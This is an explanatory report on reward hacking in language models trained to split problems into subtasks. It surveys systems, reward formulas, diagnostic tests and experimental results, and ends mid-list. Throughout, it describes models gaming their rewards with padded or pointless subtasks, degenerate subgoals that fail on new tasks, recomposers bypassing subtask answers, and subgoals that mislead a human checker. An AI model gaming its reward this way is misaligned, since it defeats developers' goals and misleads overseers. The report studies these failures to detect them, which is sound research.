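# Reward hacking in decomposition-based training: how a model that splits up problems can score well without splitting them usefully

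## How a model is trained to split up problems

In decomposition-based training, developers train a language model to break a hard problem into smaller ones, which other models or further copies of the same model then solve. They hope this will let models solve harder problems, because a model that almost never writes a whole contest program correctly may still manage each of its helper functions. They also hope it will help with oversight, since a person who could not judge a large piece of work may be able to judge its pieces. But the model is trained to maximise a numerical reward, and the usual rewards measure something narrower than whether a split is useful. A model can score well with subtasks that contribute nothing to the answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

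The decomposer is the model that learns to split problems. A solver is a model that answers a subtask, and it is frozen if its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, stay the same while the decomposer trains. A recomposer combines the subtask answers into a final answer. It is often the solver, but it can also be a plain program. For example, *DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026) splits programming problems into Python functions, then uses a program to assemble the finished functions and run them against tests.

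Training can reward the final answer, the subtasks, or both. A final-answer reward depends only on whether that answer is correct. A subtask grader, which may be a person, a model or another program, scores individual subtasks or their answers.

### A sum in four parts

A convenient example from *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the small problem of finding the sum of all multiples of 3 between 100 and 200.

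A good split has four subtasks. Two are to find the first multiple of 3 in the range (102) and the last (198). The third is to count the multiples from 102 to 198. They are 3 apart, so there are (198 − 102)/3 + 1 = 33. The fourth is to find their average, which for evenly spaced numbers is the midpoint of the first and the last, 150. The recomposer multiplies 33 by 150 to get the sum, 4,950.

The count and the average both depend on the first two answers, so something has to pass those answers along. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025), the trained model does this with an access list, which specifies the earlier answers the worker model receives for each subtask.

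### One training step

In each training step, the decomposer splits the same problem several times. The splits differ because a language model picks each piece of text at random from a probability distribution. Suppose the decomposer writes four splits. For each one, the solver answers the subtasks, the recomposer combines the answers, and a program compares the result with the reference answer, 4,950. If three results match and the fourth is 4,800, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.

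The algorithm then turns each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse that split did than the others in its group. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, train a decomposer for mathematics problems with this formula for the *i*-th of *G* samples:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma}$$

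Here *R*ᵢ is the sample's reward, *R̄* is the average reward of all *G* samples, and σ is the standard deviation of their rewards, a measure of spread. In the example, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful split gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the failed one gets about −1.73. Training adjusts the decomposer's weights to make the text of the successful splits more probable and the text of the failed split less probable. If only one of the four splits had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +1.73, so a rare success changes the weights more than a common one.

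This method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization. It also limits how far a single update can shift the probabilities and penalizes the decomposer for drifting from an earlier copy of itself.

When the splits in a group all succeed or all fail, their advantages are all zero and the decomposer learns nothing from that problem. Zhou and colleagues therefore send a problem to a stronger solver next time if all attempts failed, and to a weaker one if all succeeded. Group sizes vary between papers. Chen and colleagues draw 32 samples per question, while Decugis and colleagues draw 8 splits per problem and have each function written 8 times.

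The formula gives every token of a response (a word or a fragment of one) the same advantage. If a split contains the four good subtasks plus a fifth that does nothing, and the final answer is 4,950, training reinforces the fifth subtask as much as the other four. Training can correct this only by comparing the split with others, and only if leaner splits succeed more often.

### What each reward measures

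In the running example, the final-answer reward depends only on whether the result equals 4,950. This check is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it gives very little information about the steps. A solver might ignore the limits of the range and answer 99 and 201 for the first and last multiples. Their average is still 150, so if the solver gets the count right, the recomposer still arrives at 4,950 and the decomposer gets its full reward, although two of the four answers were wrong. It is just as possible for a faultless split to get no reward. If a solver divides 96 by 3 and forgets to add 1, it reports 32 multiples and the total comes out at 4,800. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) gives this mismatch between the final answer and the steps as a reason to keep solvers frozen while training an orchestrator, a decomposer that also assigns the subtasks to agents.

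The reward also doesn't depend on where 4,950 came from. A solver that can see the original problem may work out the sum itself.

A subtask grader can catch the miscount if it has the correct count or can work it out. For most problems, the subtasks have no reference answers because they did not exist until the decomposer wrote them. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) rely on the final answer for this reason in *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability*. A grader that looks at one subtask at a time can also miss flaws in the split itself. It would give full marks for a correct answer to whether 102 is divisible by 3, which the sum does not need, and it would not penalize a split that stopped after 102 and 198.

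### Splits that people demonstrated

Researchers proposed training models on decompositions before they began rewarding decompositions. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification for tasks so large that a person can neither demonstrate them nor judge the outcome. A human expert receives a question, writes a subquestion, and reads the current AI agent's answer. After a fixed number of these rounds, the expert writes a final answer. A second model learns from the transcripts to predict the expert's subquestions and final answers, and then takes the expert's place. The agent trains on the resulting question-and-answer pairs. As the agent improves, its better subanswers lead to better final answers, which become its next training targets.

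In this report's terms, the second model is both decomposer and recomposer, and the agent is the solver. Neither receives a reward. The decomposer is trained only to write what the expert would have written, so it may produce a pointless subquestion because the expert wrote one or because it imitates the expert poorly, but never because such a subquestion was rewarded.

Christiano and colleagues ran modest experiments on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hard-coded algorithm in place of the human. The agent learned the tasks almost as well as one trained directly on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while direct training needed tens of millions of solved examples. The smaller number is encouraging, but the researchers were clear that they had not shown whether people can decompose messy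 real tasks at all. They named reinforcement learning as a likely next step.

The non-profit Ought's *Factored Cognition* project explored whether people could solve difficult problems by combining many small contributions from individuals who do not know the whole problem. In a talk about the project, Ought (2018) described workspaces in which a person spends perhaps 15 minutes on one question. The person can take notes, reply, or pass subquestions to other people, who work in the same way. To multiply two large numbers, for example, one person would hand out several smaller multiplications and add up the results. Ought planned to record these actions and train models to imitate them.

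The talk contrasted this "internal supervision" of the reasoning steps with the more common external supervision, which covers only success at the task. It argued that, with internal supervision, a bad outcome could only come about through a chain of steps that people endorse. Ought thought this was far from a guarantee but a better starting point. Imitation was also difficult in practice. In a side project on predicting people's considered judgements, Ought had so far struggled to make better than trivial predictions.

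### Rewards in place of demonstrations

Imitation also limits the decomposer to splits that suited somebody else, so it cannot learn which subquestions help its own solver. Reinforcement learning provides that information, and two systems from 2023 and 2024 are early examples of the switch from imitation.

In *Small Language Models Fine-tuned to Coordinate Larger Language Models Improve Complex Reasoning*, Juneja, Dutta and colleagues (2023) built a system named DaSLaM around a solver they could not retrain, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Their decomposer was a much smaller open model with 13 billion parameters. The solver first attempts the problem alone. The decomposer reads the problem and the attempt and writes subquestions, which the solver answers one after another. The solver then gets the original question again, with all the subquestions and answers as context.

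Training still started with imitation, though of a model and not of people: text-davinci-003 wrote subquestions for 7,000 problems and the decomposer learned to reproduce them. After that came reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization, an older algorithm that judges each action against a learned estimate of future reward instead of against a group. Juneja and colleagues wanted the decomposer to receive some signal about its subquestions as well as about the result, so they added up five terms:

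- the number of distinct nouns and numbers in the subquestions, divided by the number in the original question;
- for each subquestion, one point if the answer concerns the quantity asked for, plus a score for how similar the texts of question and answer are;
- the share of the reference solution's arithmetic operations that the solver carries out in the same order;
- how close the solver's reasoning comes to the reference solution, compared with its unaided attempt;
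- one point for a correct final answer.

The per-subquestion term is a sum in which each subquestion can earn up to 2 points, so it grows with the number of subquestions. Four subquestions about the multiples of 3 could earn up to 8 points, while the correct final answer, 4,950, earns only 1. The term also does not measure whether the answers are right. In the paper's worked example, one worker can paint a house in 12 hours, and the subquestion is how many such workers could paint it in 3 hours. The solver answers 3 instead of 4, but the subquestion still earns about 1.70 points.

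DaSLaM raised the solver's accuracy on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, from 41.6% with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 54.5%. Subquestions from an untrained GPT-3.5 decomposer raised it only to 45.4%. It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the reward, because none of the comparison variants removed the reinforcement learning or any individual reward term. They withheld the solver's first attempt, retrained the solver, or swapped in the untrained decomposer.

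The decomposer may have produced the published failures by copying its demonstrations rather than by hacking the reward. In a problem about an escalator, one of the four subquestions repeats the original question and two ask for figures that the problem already states. Such questions would score well on the per-subquestion term, because the answers echo their wording. But the demonstrations had the same flaw. In the sample that Juneja and colleagues print, the problem mentions 15 boots on a field, and a subquestion asks how many boots were on the field.

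The follow-up system, which Juneja, Dutta and Chakraborty (2024), in *LM²*, describe, added a trained subtask grader. The solver was again a frozen GPT-3.5 model. The decomposer now wrote subquestions one at a time, each in light of the answers so far, and a verifier model sorted every answer into one of nine classes. Each class carried a reward:

| Verifier's verdict on the solver's answer | Reward |
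|---|---|
| Misunderstood the question | −0.20 |
| Conceptual mistake | −0.15 |
| Procedural mistake | −0.15 |
| Computational mistake | −0.05 |
| Mistake in the first step | −0.20 |
| Mistake in the first half | −0.12 |
| Mistake in the second half | −0.08 |
| Mistake in the last step | −0.08 |
| No mistake | +1.00 |

The formula penalizes the decomposer for errors that the solver makes. Misunderstanding a subquestion carries a heavier penalty than a calculation error. The reasoning is that a misunderstood subquestion was probably incoherent or too hard, while a calculation error is weak evidence of a bad split and could be prevented by an external tool. The formula also multiplies the reward for the *k*-th subquestion by γ^*k*, where γ is a number below 1, so both penalties and rewards are larger for early subquestions than for late ones.

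In the sum, if the third subquestion asks for the count and the solver answers 32, the decomposer loses 0.05γ³ for that answer and earns γ, γ² and γ⁴ for the three correct ones. The total is well above zero even though the final answer, 4,800, is wrong, because the reward as printed contains no term for the final answer. A faultless answer is worth five times the largest single penalty, and the verifier judges each answer without considering whether the subquestion was worth asking.

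Juneja and colleagues tested the effect of reinforcement learning by swapping in the decomposer from before that stage. Accuracy on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions, fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points. Training on the verifier's verdicts therefore improved final answers, even though the reward never measured them. This is decent evidence that the verdicts tracked something useful at this scale of training, but it doesn't show whether they would still do so under much heavier optimisation. Christiano and colleagues warned in 2018 that aggressively optimising a stand-in for the real goal can produce pathological behaviour.

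In 2018 the model learned by imitation, so a good split was one that a demonstrator would have written, whereas these systems use reinforcement learning, which favors any split that scores well, even if people would object to it. This is also why reinforcement learning is attractive, since the decomposer can find splits that suit its solver and that no demonstrator would have thought of.

### Four design choices

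Later systems mostly keep this loop and vary four things, and these largely settle which kinds of gaming are open to the decomposer.

A frozen solver cannot adapt to the decomposer's habits, so any gain during training has to come from what the decomposer writes. A solver that has the original problem can reach the right answer without help from the subtasks, while one without it depends entirely on the decomposer's text, which may then contain too much of the solution. Graders differ in the information available to them. In *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026), where the task is to write a program from sample inputs and outputs, the correct subprogram is known, and a subgoal scores well if it makes the solver likely to produce that subprogram. Adding up subtask scores can reward the decomposer simply for writing more subtasks, which a single score for the whole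 cannot do.

Few details of commercial systems are public. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes Kimi K2.5 as the most openly documented industrial case of a trained orchestrator it found, but says that outsiders could not reproduce the full training details.

| System | Solver frozen? | Original problem in the solver's input? | Source of the decomposer's reward | Subtask scores summed? |
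|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification, Christiano and colleagues | No, it learns throughout | No, only the subquestion and shared background facts | None, the decomposer imitates | No scores |
| DaSLaM, Juneja and colleagues | Yes | Yes, before and after the subquestions | Formulas, some using a reference solution, plus the final answer | Yes, in one of five terms |
| LM², Juneja and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Trained verifier model | One score per subquestion, discounted by position |
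| Kimi K2.5, Kimi Team | Yes | Each agent receives an assigned subtask | Overall result, plus temporary rewards for starting agents and for finished subtasks | No, a finish rate |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Final answer (one correct attempt is enough) and a format check | No subtask scores |
| Liang and colleagues | No, one model splits and solves | Yes | Final answer, with checks on format and number of subproblems | No subtask scores |
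| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | No, only a rewritten version | Final answer, minus a penalty for leaking it | No subtask scores |
| Decugis and colleagues | While the decomposer trains; afterwards the solver trains in turn | Function descriptions and, in the formal model, the problem | Tests on the assembled program | No subtask scores |
| *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* | Yes | The subtask that the subgoal sets up | How likely the solver is to produce the known subprogram | No, one subgoal per training example |

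## When an odd-looking split counts as reward hacking

A decomposer hacks its reward when training makes a kind of split more common because it scores well, even though it is no more useful than the splits it replaces. A split is useful if it leads the solver to correct answers it would otherwise miss. If the developers also want people to check the work, the subtasks have to mean what they appear to mean, and a split that improves accuracy can still fail this requirement.

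Formal definitions of reward hacking compare the reward used in training, called the proxy, with the true reward, which captures what the developers want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first such definition, which calls a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. This standard is so strict that, if the model may behave in any way at all, two rewards meet it only when one of them is constant.

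Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, chose a more workable threshold. They start from a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving before optimisation, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward across that behaviour. Hacking occurs when a model optimised for the proxy ends up with less true reward than the base policy:

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

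Here *J* is the expected reward, *R* the true reward and π the trained model's behaviour. In one of their simulations, the proxy is the average speed of traffic and the true goal is short commutes. The trained cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic speeds up while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

For a decomposer, the natural base policy is the same model before reinforcement learning. But this threshold applies to the model's behaviour as a whole, so it would miss a decomposer that becomes more accurate overall and also repeats every subtask to collect extra points. The definition at the start of this section catches the repetition because it compares kinds of split.

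### Poor splits, unusual splits and cheating solvers

Suppose the decomposer asks the solver to list every multiple of 3 between 100 and 200 and add them up in one go. The solver misses 102 and reports 4,848. This split is poor, but it is a mistake rather than reward hacking, because it earns no reward and training makes it rarer.

Now suppose the decomposer asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 34 to 66, and then for three times the result. This split is good, but it looks odd because 34 is neither a multiple of 3 nor in the range. The multiples of 3 from 102 to 198 are three times the numbers from 34 to 66, so tripling their sum gives the right total. The first answer is 1,650 and the second is 4,950.

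Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) put such cases on a spectrum in *Specification gaming*. Move 37, a pivotal move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts, is at one end. A robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one is at the other. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. Krakovna and colleagues wrote that they had no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

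The solver can also cheat by itself. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes models that guess an answer to a science problem and verify it instead of deriving it, and conjectures that training on final answers encourages this. A solver could likewise guess and check the sum, ignoring four sensible subtasks. If the solver is frozen, it had this habit before the decomposer's training began, so the decomposer is hacking only if it learns to write splits that trigger the habit.

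### Three tests

The new-problem test measures whether the decomposer's splits still make the solver right more often than it is without them, on problems that the decomposer did not train on. For the sum of the multiples of 3 between 200 and 300, the odd split is to add the numbers from 67 to 100 and multiply the result by 3. The numbers add up to 2,839, and three times that is 8,517, the correct total.

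The swap test gives the same splits to a different solver. The edit test changes a subtask answer and checks whether the final answer changes with it. For example, if someone changes a subtask answer from 1,650 to 1,600, the recomposer should return 4,800.

The table gives the expected outcomes for six constructed cases. The fourth case assumes that the grader rewards each correct subtask answer and that the recomposer can see the original problem.

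| Split | Helps on new problems? | Helps a different solver? | Final answer follows an edit? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First multiple, last multiple, count, average | Yes | Yes | Yes | Useful |
| Add 34 to 66, then triple | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unusual but useful |
| List all the multiples and add them in one go | Rarely | Perhaps, if it is stronger | Yes | Honest but poor |
| "Is 102 divisible by 3?", asked four times | No | No | No, it stays at 4,950 | Reward hacking |
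| A meaningless phrase after which this solver happens to write 4,950 | No | No | Yes, the recomposer copies the subtask answer | Reward hacking |
| The usual four subtasks, but the solver guesses the total | No | Yes, if it does the subtasks | No | Cheating by the solver |

No single column separates the hacks from the rest. Using the edit test alone, we would miss the meaningless phrase and wrongly attribute the guessing solver's behavior to the decomposer. Even all three columns together miss a subtask that contains the finished answer, because it would help on new problems and help other solvers, and editing it would change the solver's answer. Such subtasks need a separate check.

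### How reliable the tests are

Good splits often still work with a different solver. *SCOPE* (2026) breaks written policies into simple yes-or-no checks that a language model carries out. Its decompositions, found using the small model gpt-5.4-nano, also ran on five open-weight models without further tuning. Each model's average gain over running the same task whole was 13 to 22 percentage points.

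A failed swap is weaker evidence. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts tuned for one model on other models. Of 49 pairings, 31 improved, 16 got worse and 2 stayed the same. So a prompt that suits one model can hurt another without any gaming, and the same is presumably true of subtasks.

Unreadable wording doesn't prove reward hacking either. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used two models to search for strings that look like noise to people but that a model can translate back into the original text. On simple arithmetic word problems, five other models averaged 54% with the noisy versions, 88% with the plain ones and 27% with shuffled words and stray symbols. A garbled subtask could therefore pass the swap test and still be useless to a person trying to check the work.

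The edit test has been used the longest. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a model insert a mistake into one reasoning step, regenerate the later steps and answer again. The final answer changed for 9.6% of questions when the model used ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 28.7% when it split the question into subquestions, and 33.6% when it also answered each subquestion in a separate context.

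Not every mistake should change the answer, as the wrong limits 99 and 201 showed in the running example, so 33.6% may be less low than it looks. An edit is informative only if we know what the answer should be afterwards. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate answers into the final one. In its fact-checking task, 12 models gave verdicts consistent with their own yes-or-no sub-answers 72% of the time on average, but their verdicts were consistent both before and after an edit only 49% of the time.

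When a tool applied the rule, the gap nearly vanished in most cases. So a recomposer can fail the edit test by combining answers badly as well as by ignoring them. But a correct answer before the edit doesn't rule out a shortcut. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) adds cues to its problems, and these cues stay the same when a step changes. A model that relies on the cue can answer correctly before the edit and still fail after it.

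### Subgoals that suit the solver

Comparing a split with a reference split takes less work. *OrchestraBench* (2026) does this for arithmetic tasks with a standard three-step solution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every final answer right whether or not it planned first, but it produced all the reference sub-results when it planned and only 37% when it didn't. The comparison therefore detects a missing split that checking the final answer would not. It is much less reliable for judging whether an unfamiliar split is bad.

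The best evidence for this comes from *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, by Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues. The task is to find a program from sample inputs and outputs, such as one that turns the list [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4]. The reference program subtracts 2 from each number, keeps the positive results and doubles them. The decomposer proposes a subgoal, the list that the next step should produce, which here is [7, −1, 2, −2, −1]. The solver, called a synthesizer, writes a one-step subprogram to produce that list. The system runs the subprogram and repeats the process until it reaches the target output.

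Earlier systems of this type trained the decomposer only to imitate reference subgoals. But a subgoal can be close to the reference and still be useless. For example, the guess [7, 0, 2, 3, −1] matches the reference in three of five positions, but no available operation can produce it, because the operation would have to turn the two 1s in the input into different numbers.

Zenkner and colleagues therefore added a reward from a frozen synthesizer. For a proposed subgoal *O* and current inputs *I*, the reward is

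$$R(O) = -\operatorname{CE}\big(\operatorname{Synth}(I, O),\; p^*\big)$$

where *p*\* is the reference subprogram. CE is cross-entropy, which is low when the synthesizer gives *p*\* a high probability. If we treat the subprogram as a single unit, a probability of 0.5 gives a reward of −0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives −2.30. The reference subgoal appears nowhere in the formula.

At each training step, the decomposer samples one subgoal at random and also writes the one it currently favors. The advantage *A* is the sampled subgoal's reward minus the favored one's. The full loss, which training minimises, is

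$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} - \mathbb{E}\big[A \log \pi(O \mid s)\big] - 0.01\,H(\pi)$$

The first term is the imitation loss, the decomposer's cross-entropy on the reference subgoal. The second raises a sampled subgoal's probability in the current state *s*, π(*O* | *s*), if the subgoal beat the favored one and lowers it if the subgoal did worse. The third rewards entropy *H*, a measure of variety, so that the decomposer doesn't settle on one kind of subgoal too early.

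The comparison decomposer used the same synthesizer, data and search, but was trained with only the imitation loss. The table shows averages over five training runs on Deepcoder and Lambdabeam, two small languages for list-processing programs. In each cell, the first figure is for imitation alone and the second is for imitation plus solver feedback.

| Test tasks | Subgoal matches the reference | Synthesizer writes the reference subprogram | Whole task solved |
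|---|---|---|---|
| Deepcoder, lengths seen in training | 79.2% → 31.7% | 73.0% → 87.2% | 66.5% → 73.6% |
| Deepcoder, longer programs | 63.3% → 21.5% | 64.3% → 79.8% | 33.3% → 40.7% |
| Lambdabeam, lengths seen in training | 69.9% → 33.7% | 54.2% → 61.9% | 58.5% → 64.9% |
| Lambdabeam, longer programs | 48.5% → 21.4% | 41.3% → 49.0% | 28.5% → 32.5% |

The decomposer trained with solver feedback produced subgoals that matched the reference less than half as often, yet the synthesizer did better with them in every setting. Zenkner and colleagues call this the accuracy paradox. They also ran a control on Robustfill, a set of text-editing tasks with a fixed order of steps. The two decomposers tied at 94.1%, as they had predicted, because there was no choice of split to improve.

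These odd subgoals pass the new-problem test. They helped on longer programs, and the solver-trained decomposer solved 42.3% of 129 tasks from an independent benchmark, compared with 33.0%. The swap test is unresolved because the decomposer was trained against one synthesizer, and the researchers say it would need retraining for another.

On Deepcoder, the synthesizer wrote the reference subprogram in 87.2% of steps, but the subgoal matched that subprogram's true output in only 31.7%. So in at least 55% of steps, the synthesizer wrote the right code even though the subgoal had at least one wrong number. This can happen because the system never compares a subprogram's output with the subgoal. In those steps, the subgoal works as a hint to one particular solver but doesn't accurately describe the step. This is a problem for oversight, because a person who read the subgoal to follow the program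 would be misled.

Despite the paradox, reference subgoals are useful. When the researchers supplied them at test time, the same synthesizer solved 94.7% of the Deepcoder tasks of familiar length, compared with 73.6% using the trained decomposer's subgoals. But the trained decomposer also solved tasks on which the reference subgoals failed, about 63 of 2,000 on Deepcoder and 110 of 2,000 on Lambdabeam. Fewer than 2% of those solutions matched the reference program. On one task, the reference program takes five steps with a chain of subtractions, while the decomposer found a four-step solution without them.

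Zenkner and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, a pretrained language model, using separately fine-tuned versions as decomposer and synthesizer. The starting decomposer solved 56 of 200 Deepcoder tasks. After 250 more steps of imitation it solved 61, and after 250 steps that included solver feedback it solved 69. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited to a single run. The version trained with solver feedback solved 13 tasks that the imitation version missed, and missed 5 that the imitation version solved. A difference at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. They did not report how often Llama's subgoals matched the reference, so the run repeats the gain in accuracy but cannot show whether the paradox recurred.

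### The same training without imitation

When the researchers removed the imitation loss and kept the solver's feedback, the decomposer's agreement with the reference during training fell from 75–80% to 2–9%. The synthesizer's success on training tasks still rose, to 58–60% on Deepcoder and 53–54% on Lambdabeam, but the system solved fewer than 20% of test tasks. The decomposer had learned to produce degenerate subgoals that still let the synthesizer solve training tasks but were little use on other tasks.

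This counts as reward hacking under the new-problem test, although the test result comes from a single training run. With imitation, agreement was 75–80% in training but only about 32% on test tasks, and the gap is unexplained. It is safest to compare the 2–9% with the training figure.

The degenerate subgoals scored lower than the subgoals learned with the imitation loss. The synthesizer succeeded on 70–73% of Deepcoder training steps with that loss and 58–60% without it. The decomposer seems to have become stuck in a bad strategy that was easy to reach. It had started from random weights, so without imitation it had never seen a sensible subgoal. Zenkner and colleagues suggest that the synthesizer's feedback is informative only for subgoals that resemble the synthesizer's own training data.

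A pretrained language model starts out much better at splitting problems and may need less help. Chen and colleagues used no reference subquestions in their reward, and their decomposer did not collapse in this way. On four sets of mathematics problems, it wrote an average of two subquestions in about 60 tokens, which gave the solver broad guidance.

A split that differs from human decompositions therefore may or may not be reward hacking. Solver feedback lowered agreement with human decompositions in both experiments, but accuracy on new tasks improved in one and collapsed in the other. High agreement doesn't rule out gaming either, since a decomposer could copy the four textbook subtasks for the sum word for word while the recomposer works out 4,950 on its own.

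Agreement with a reference split is probably more informative when a problem leaves little choice about how to split it. To find where a film's director was born, for example, a model has to identify the director first. The order of steps is similarly fixed in Robustfill. In *APEX-Searcher* (2026), a decomposer learned to plan searches for questions that need several facts, like the one about the director, and its agreement with reference plans rose together with final accuracy.

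### Imitation as an anchor

The imitation loss works as an anchor: it lets the decomposer move toward what the solver can use, but makes it costly to go far from sensible subgoals. A more common anchor penalizes the model for drifting from its own earlier version. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a bound that explains why staying close can help:

$$\frac{\Delta J(R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta J(\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

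The left side is the gain in true reward over the base policy, and the fraction on the right is the gain in the proxy, both in standard deviations. *r* is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and χ² measures how far the trained model's behaviour has moved from that policy. If *r* is 0.8 and χ² is 1, the square root is 0.6, so the bound guarantees a true improvement only if the proxy has risen by more than 0.6 standard deviations. If *r* is 0.3 and χ² is still 1, the proxy has to rise by more than 0.95 standard deviations.

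The researchers tried this on a language model, using a large reward model to stand in for the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The true score started at 16.37. It fell to 9.16 without a penalty and rose to 16.94 with a penalty based on χ².

The bound concerns distance from a base policy, whereas Zenkner and colleagues anchored to reference subgoals, so it supports their method only by analogy. It does show that an anchor's value depends on the behaviour it keeps the model close to, and that staying close achieves little if the proxy barely tracks usefulness for that behaviour.

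Anchors can also block good changes. In coding experiments, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that a heavier penalty for drift suppressed reward hacking, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports the same problem in simpler environments. When the best behaviour was far from the reference, any penalty strong enough to stop the hacking also stopped the improvement. In a decomposer, an anchor could block splits that suit the solver but that no demonstrator would write. The anchor in Zenkner and colleagues' programming experiments was evidently loose enough to allow many of these splits, but the experiments compared only the full imitation loss with none, so the best strength is unknown.

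They also got reference subgoals automatically, because they generated the tasks from known programs. For other tasks, somebody has to write the subgoals. People can do this well for some questions. In *Is a Question Decomposition Unit All We Need?* (2022), manual decompositions improved GPT-3's performance by 24%. But the same study found questions that people struggled to split, such as "Which country is New York in?"

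A strong model can write the references instead. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) manually checked 120 model-written decompositions and concluded that strong open models usually produce usable ones, while weaker models are less reliable. But a decomposer trained on such references also learns their recurring flaws. This may have happened when Juneja and colleagues trained theirs on subquestions that asked for figures already in the problem. References are also unavailable for problems that people and models don't yet know how to split.

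## Final answers that do not depend on the subtasks

In many of these systems, the model that writes the final answer still has access to the original problem. In the running example, the recomposer could ignore all four subtask answers, add up the multiples of 3 itself and still return 4,950. Bypassing means reaching the final answer without using the subtask answers. The decomposer earns the same final-answer reward whether or not the recomposer uses the subtask answers, so it can be rewarded for subtasks that had no effect on the final answer.

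Some methods directly reward work that the final answer does not use. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), an agent receives a separate reward for each decision to delegate. If the whole task succeeds, the reward is proportional to the share of the bottom-level subtasks that the delegation produced. A delegation that produced three of four such subtasks receives three times as much reward as one that produced the fourth, whether or not anything used the three answers. The method counts all these subtasks equally because it has no signal for what each one contributed.

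Ignoring a subtask is sometimes correct. An easy problem doesn't need splitting, and a recomposer that detects a wrong subtask answer should correct it. Ignoring subtasks becomes reward hacking when training makes it more common and the decomposer keeps earning rewards for subtasks that don't affect the final answer.

### The argument that good answers need good subtasks

Liang and colleagues train one model both to split problems and to solve them. In a result they call Lemma 2.1, they argue that rewarding the final answer also rewards correct subproblem answers. Let *S*ᵢ be 1 if the answer to subproblem *i* is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let *C* be 1 if the final answer is correct. The argument has three premises:

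1. The model solves the subproblems before the original problem, so the correctness of the subproblem answers determines the chance of a correct final answer.
2. Getting one more subproblem right, with the other results unchanged, never lowers that chance, and for at least one subproblem it raises it.
3. Training can change how often the model gets each subproblem right.

The chance of a correct final answer is then a weighted average over all patterns **s** of right and wrong subproblem answers:

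$$P_\theta(C=1) = \sum_{\mathbf{s}} g(\mathbf{s})\,P_\theta(S=\mathbf{s}), \qquad g(\mathbf{s}) = P(C=1 \mid S=\mathbf{s})$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights. If training changes only how often each pattern occurs, it can raise the total only by making patterns with a high *g* more frequent. By premise 2, these tend to be the patterns with more correct answers. Liang and colleagues conclude that

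$$\operatorname{Cov}_\theta(S_i, C) \ge 0$$

so a correct answer to a subproblem either goes together with a correct final answer or, at worst, is unrelated to it.

The argument no longer holds if the model can bypass the subtasks, because it treats *g* as independent of θ, as though the last step were fixed. The same model writes the final answer, so training can also raise *g* by making the model better at reaching the answer whatever happened in the subproblems. If the recomposer always ignores the subtasks, *g* is the same for every pattern and premise 2 fails. The covariance is then zero, which still satisfies the inequality, but the reward no longer favors correct subtask answers.

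Suppose a recomposer is right 60% of the time when it works alone. When it relies on the four answers about multiples of 3, it is right 90% of the time if all four are correct and 10% of the time otherwise. Getting all four right raises the expected reward by 0.8 if the recomposer always relies on them, but by only 0.08 if it relies on them in one attempt out of ten. If the solver gets all four right only half the time, relying on them succeeds in 50% of attempts, compared with 60% for working alone, so training will push the model toward working alone.

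The proof also has a smaller gap, unrelated to bypassing. Suppose the solver can work carefully on only one of two subproblems, so it gets exactly one right each time, and the final answer depends only on the second. All three premises can hold, but a correct answer to the first subproblem goes with a wrong final answer, so the covariance is negative. The conclusion does follow if the subproblem results are independent or tend to be right together.

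### What divide-and-conquer training achieved

Liang and colleagues tested their method on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, using about 17,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, the model writes four splits. It then receives the original problem with each split and writes eight solutions, which are supposed to work through the subproblems in order and finish with the final answer. The same model therefore acts as both solver and recomposer within a single piece of text.

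A solution earns its reward if the final answer is correct. A split loses its reward in any of three cases:

- it has fewer than three subproblems;
- a program cannot extract the subproblems from the text;
- none of its eight solutions is correct, although another split of the same problem led to a correct one.

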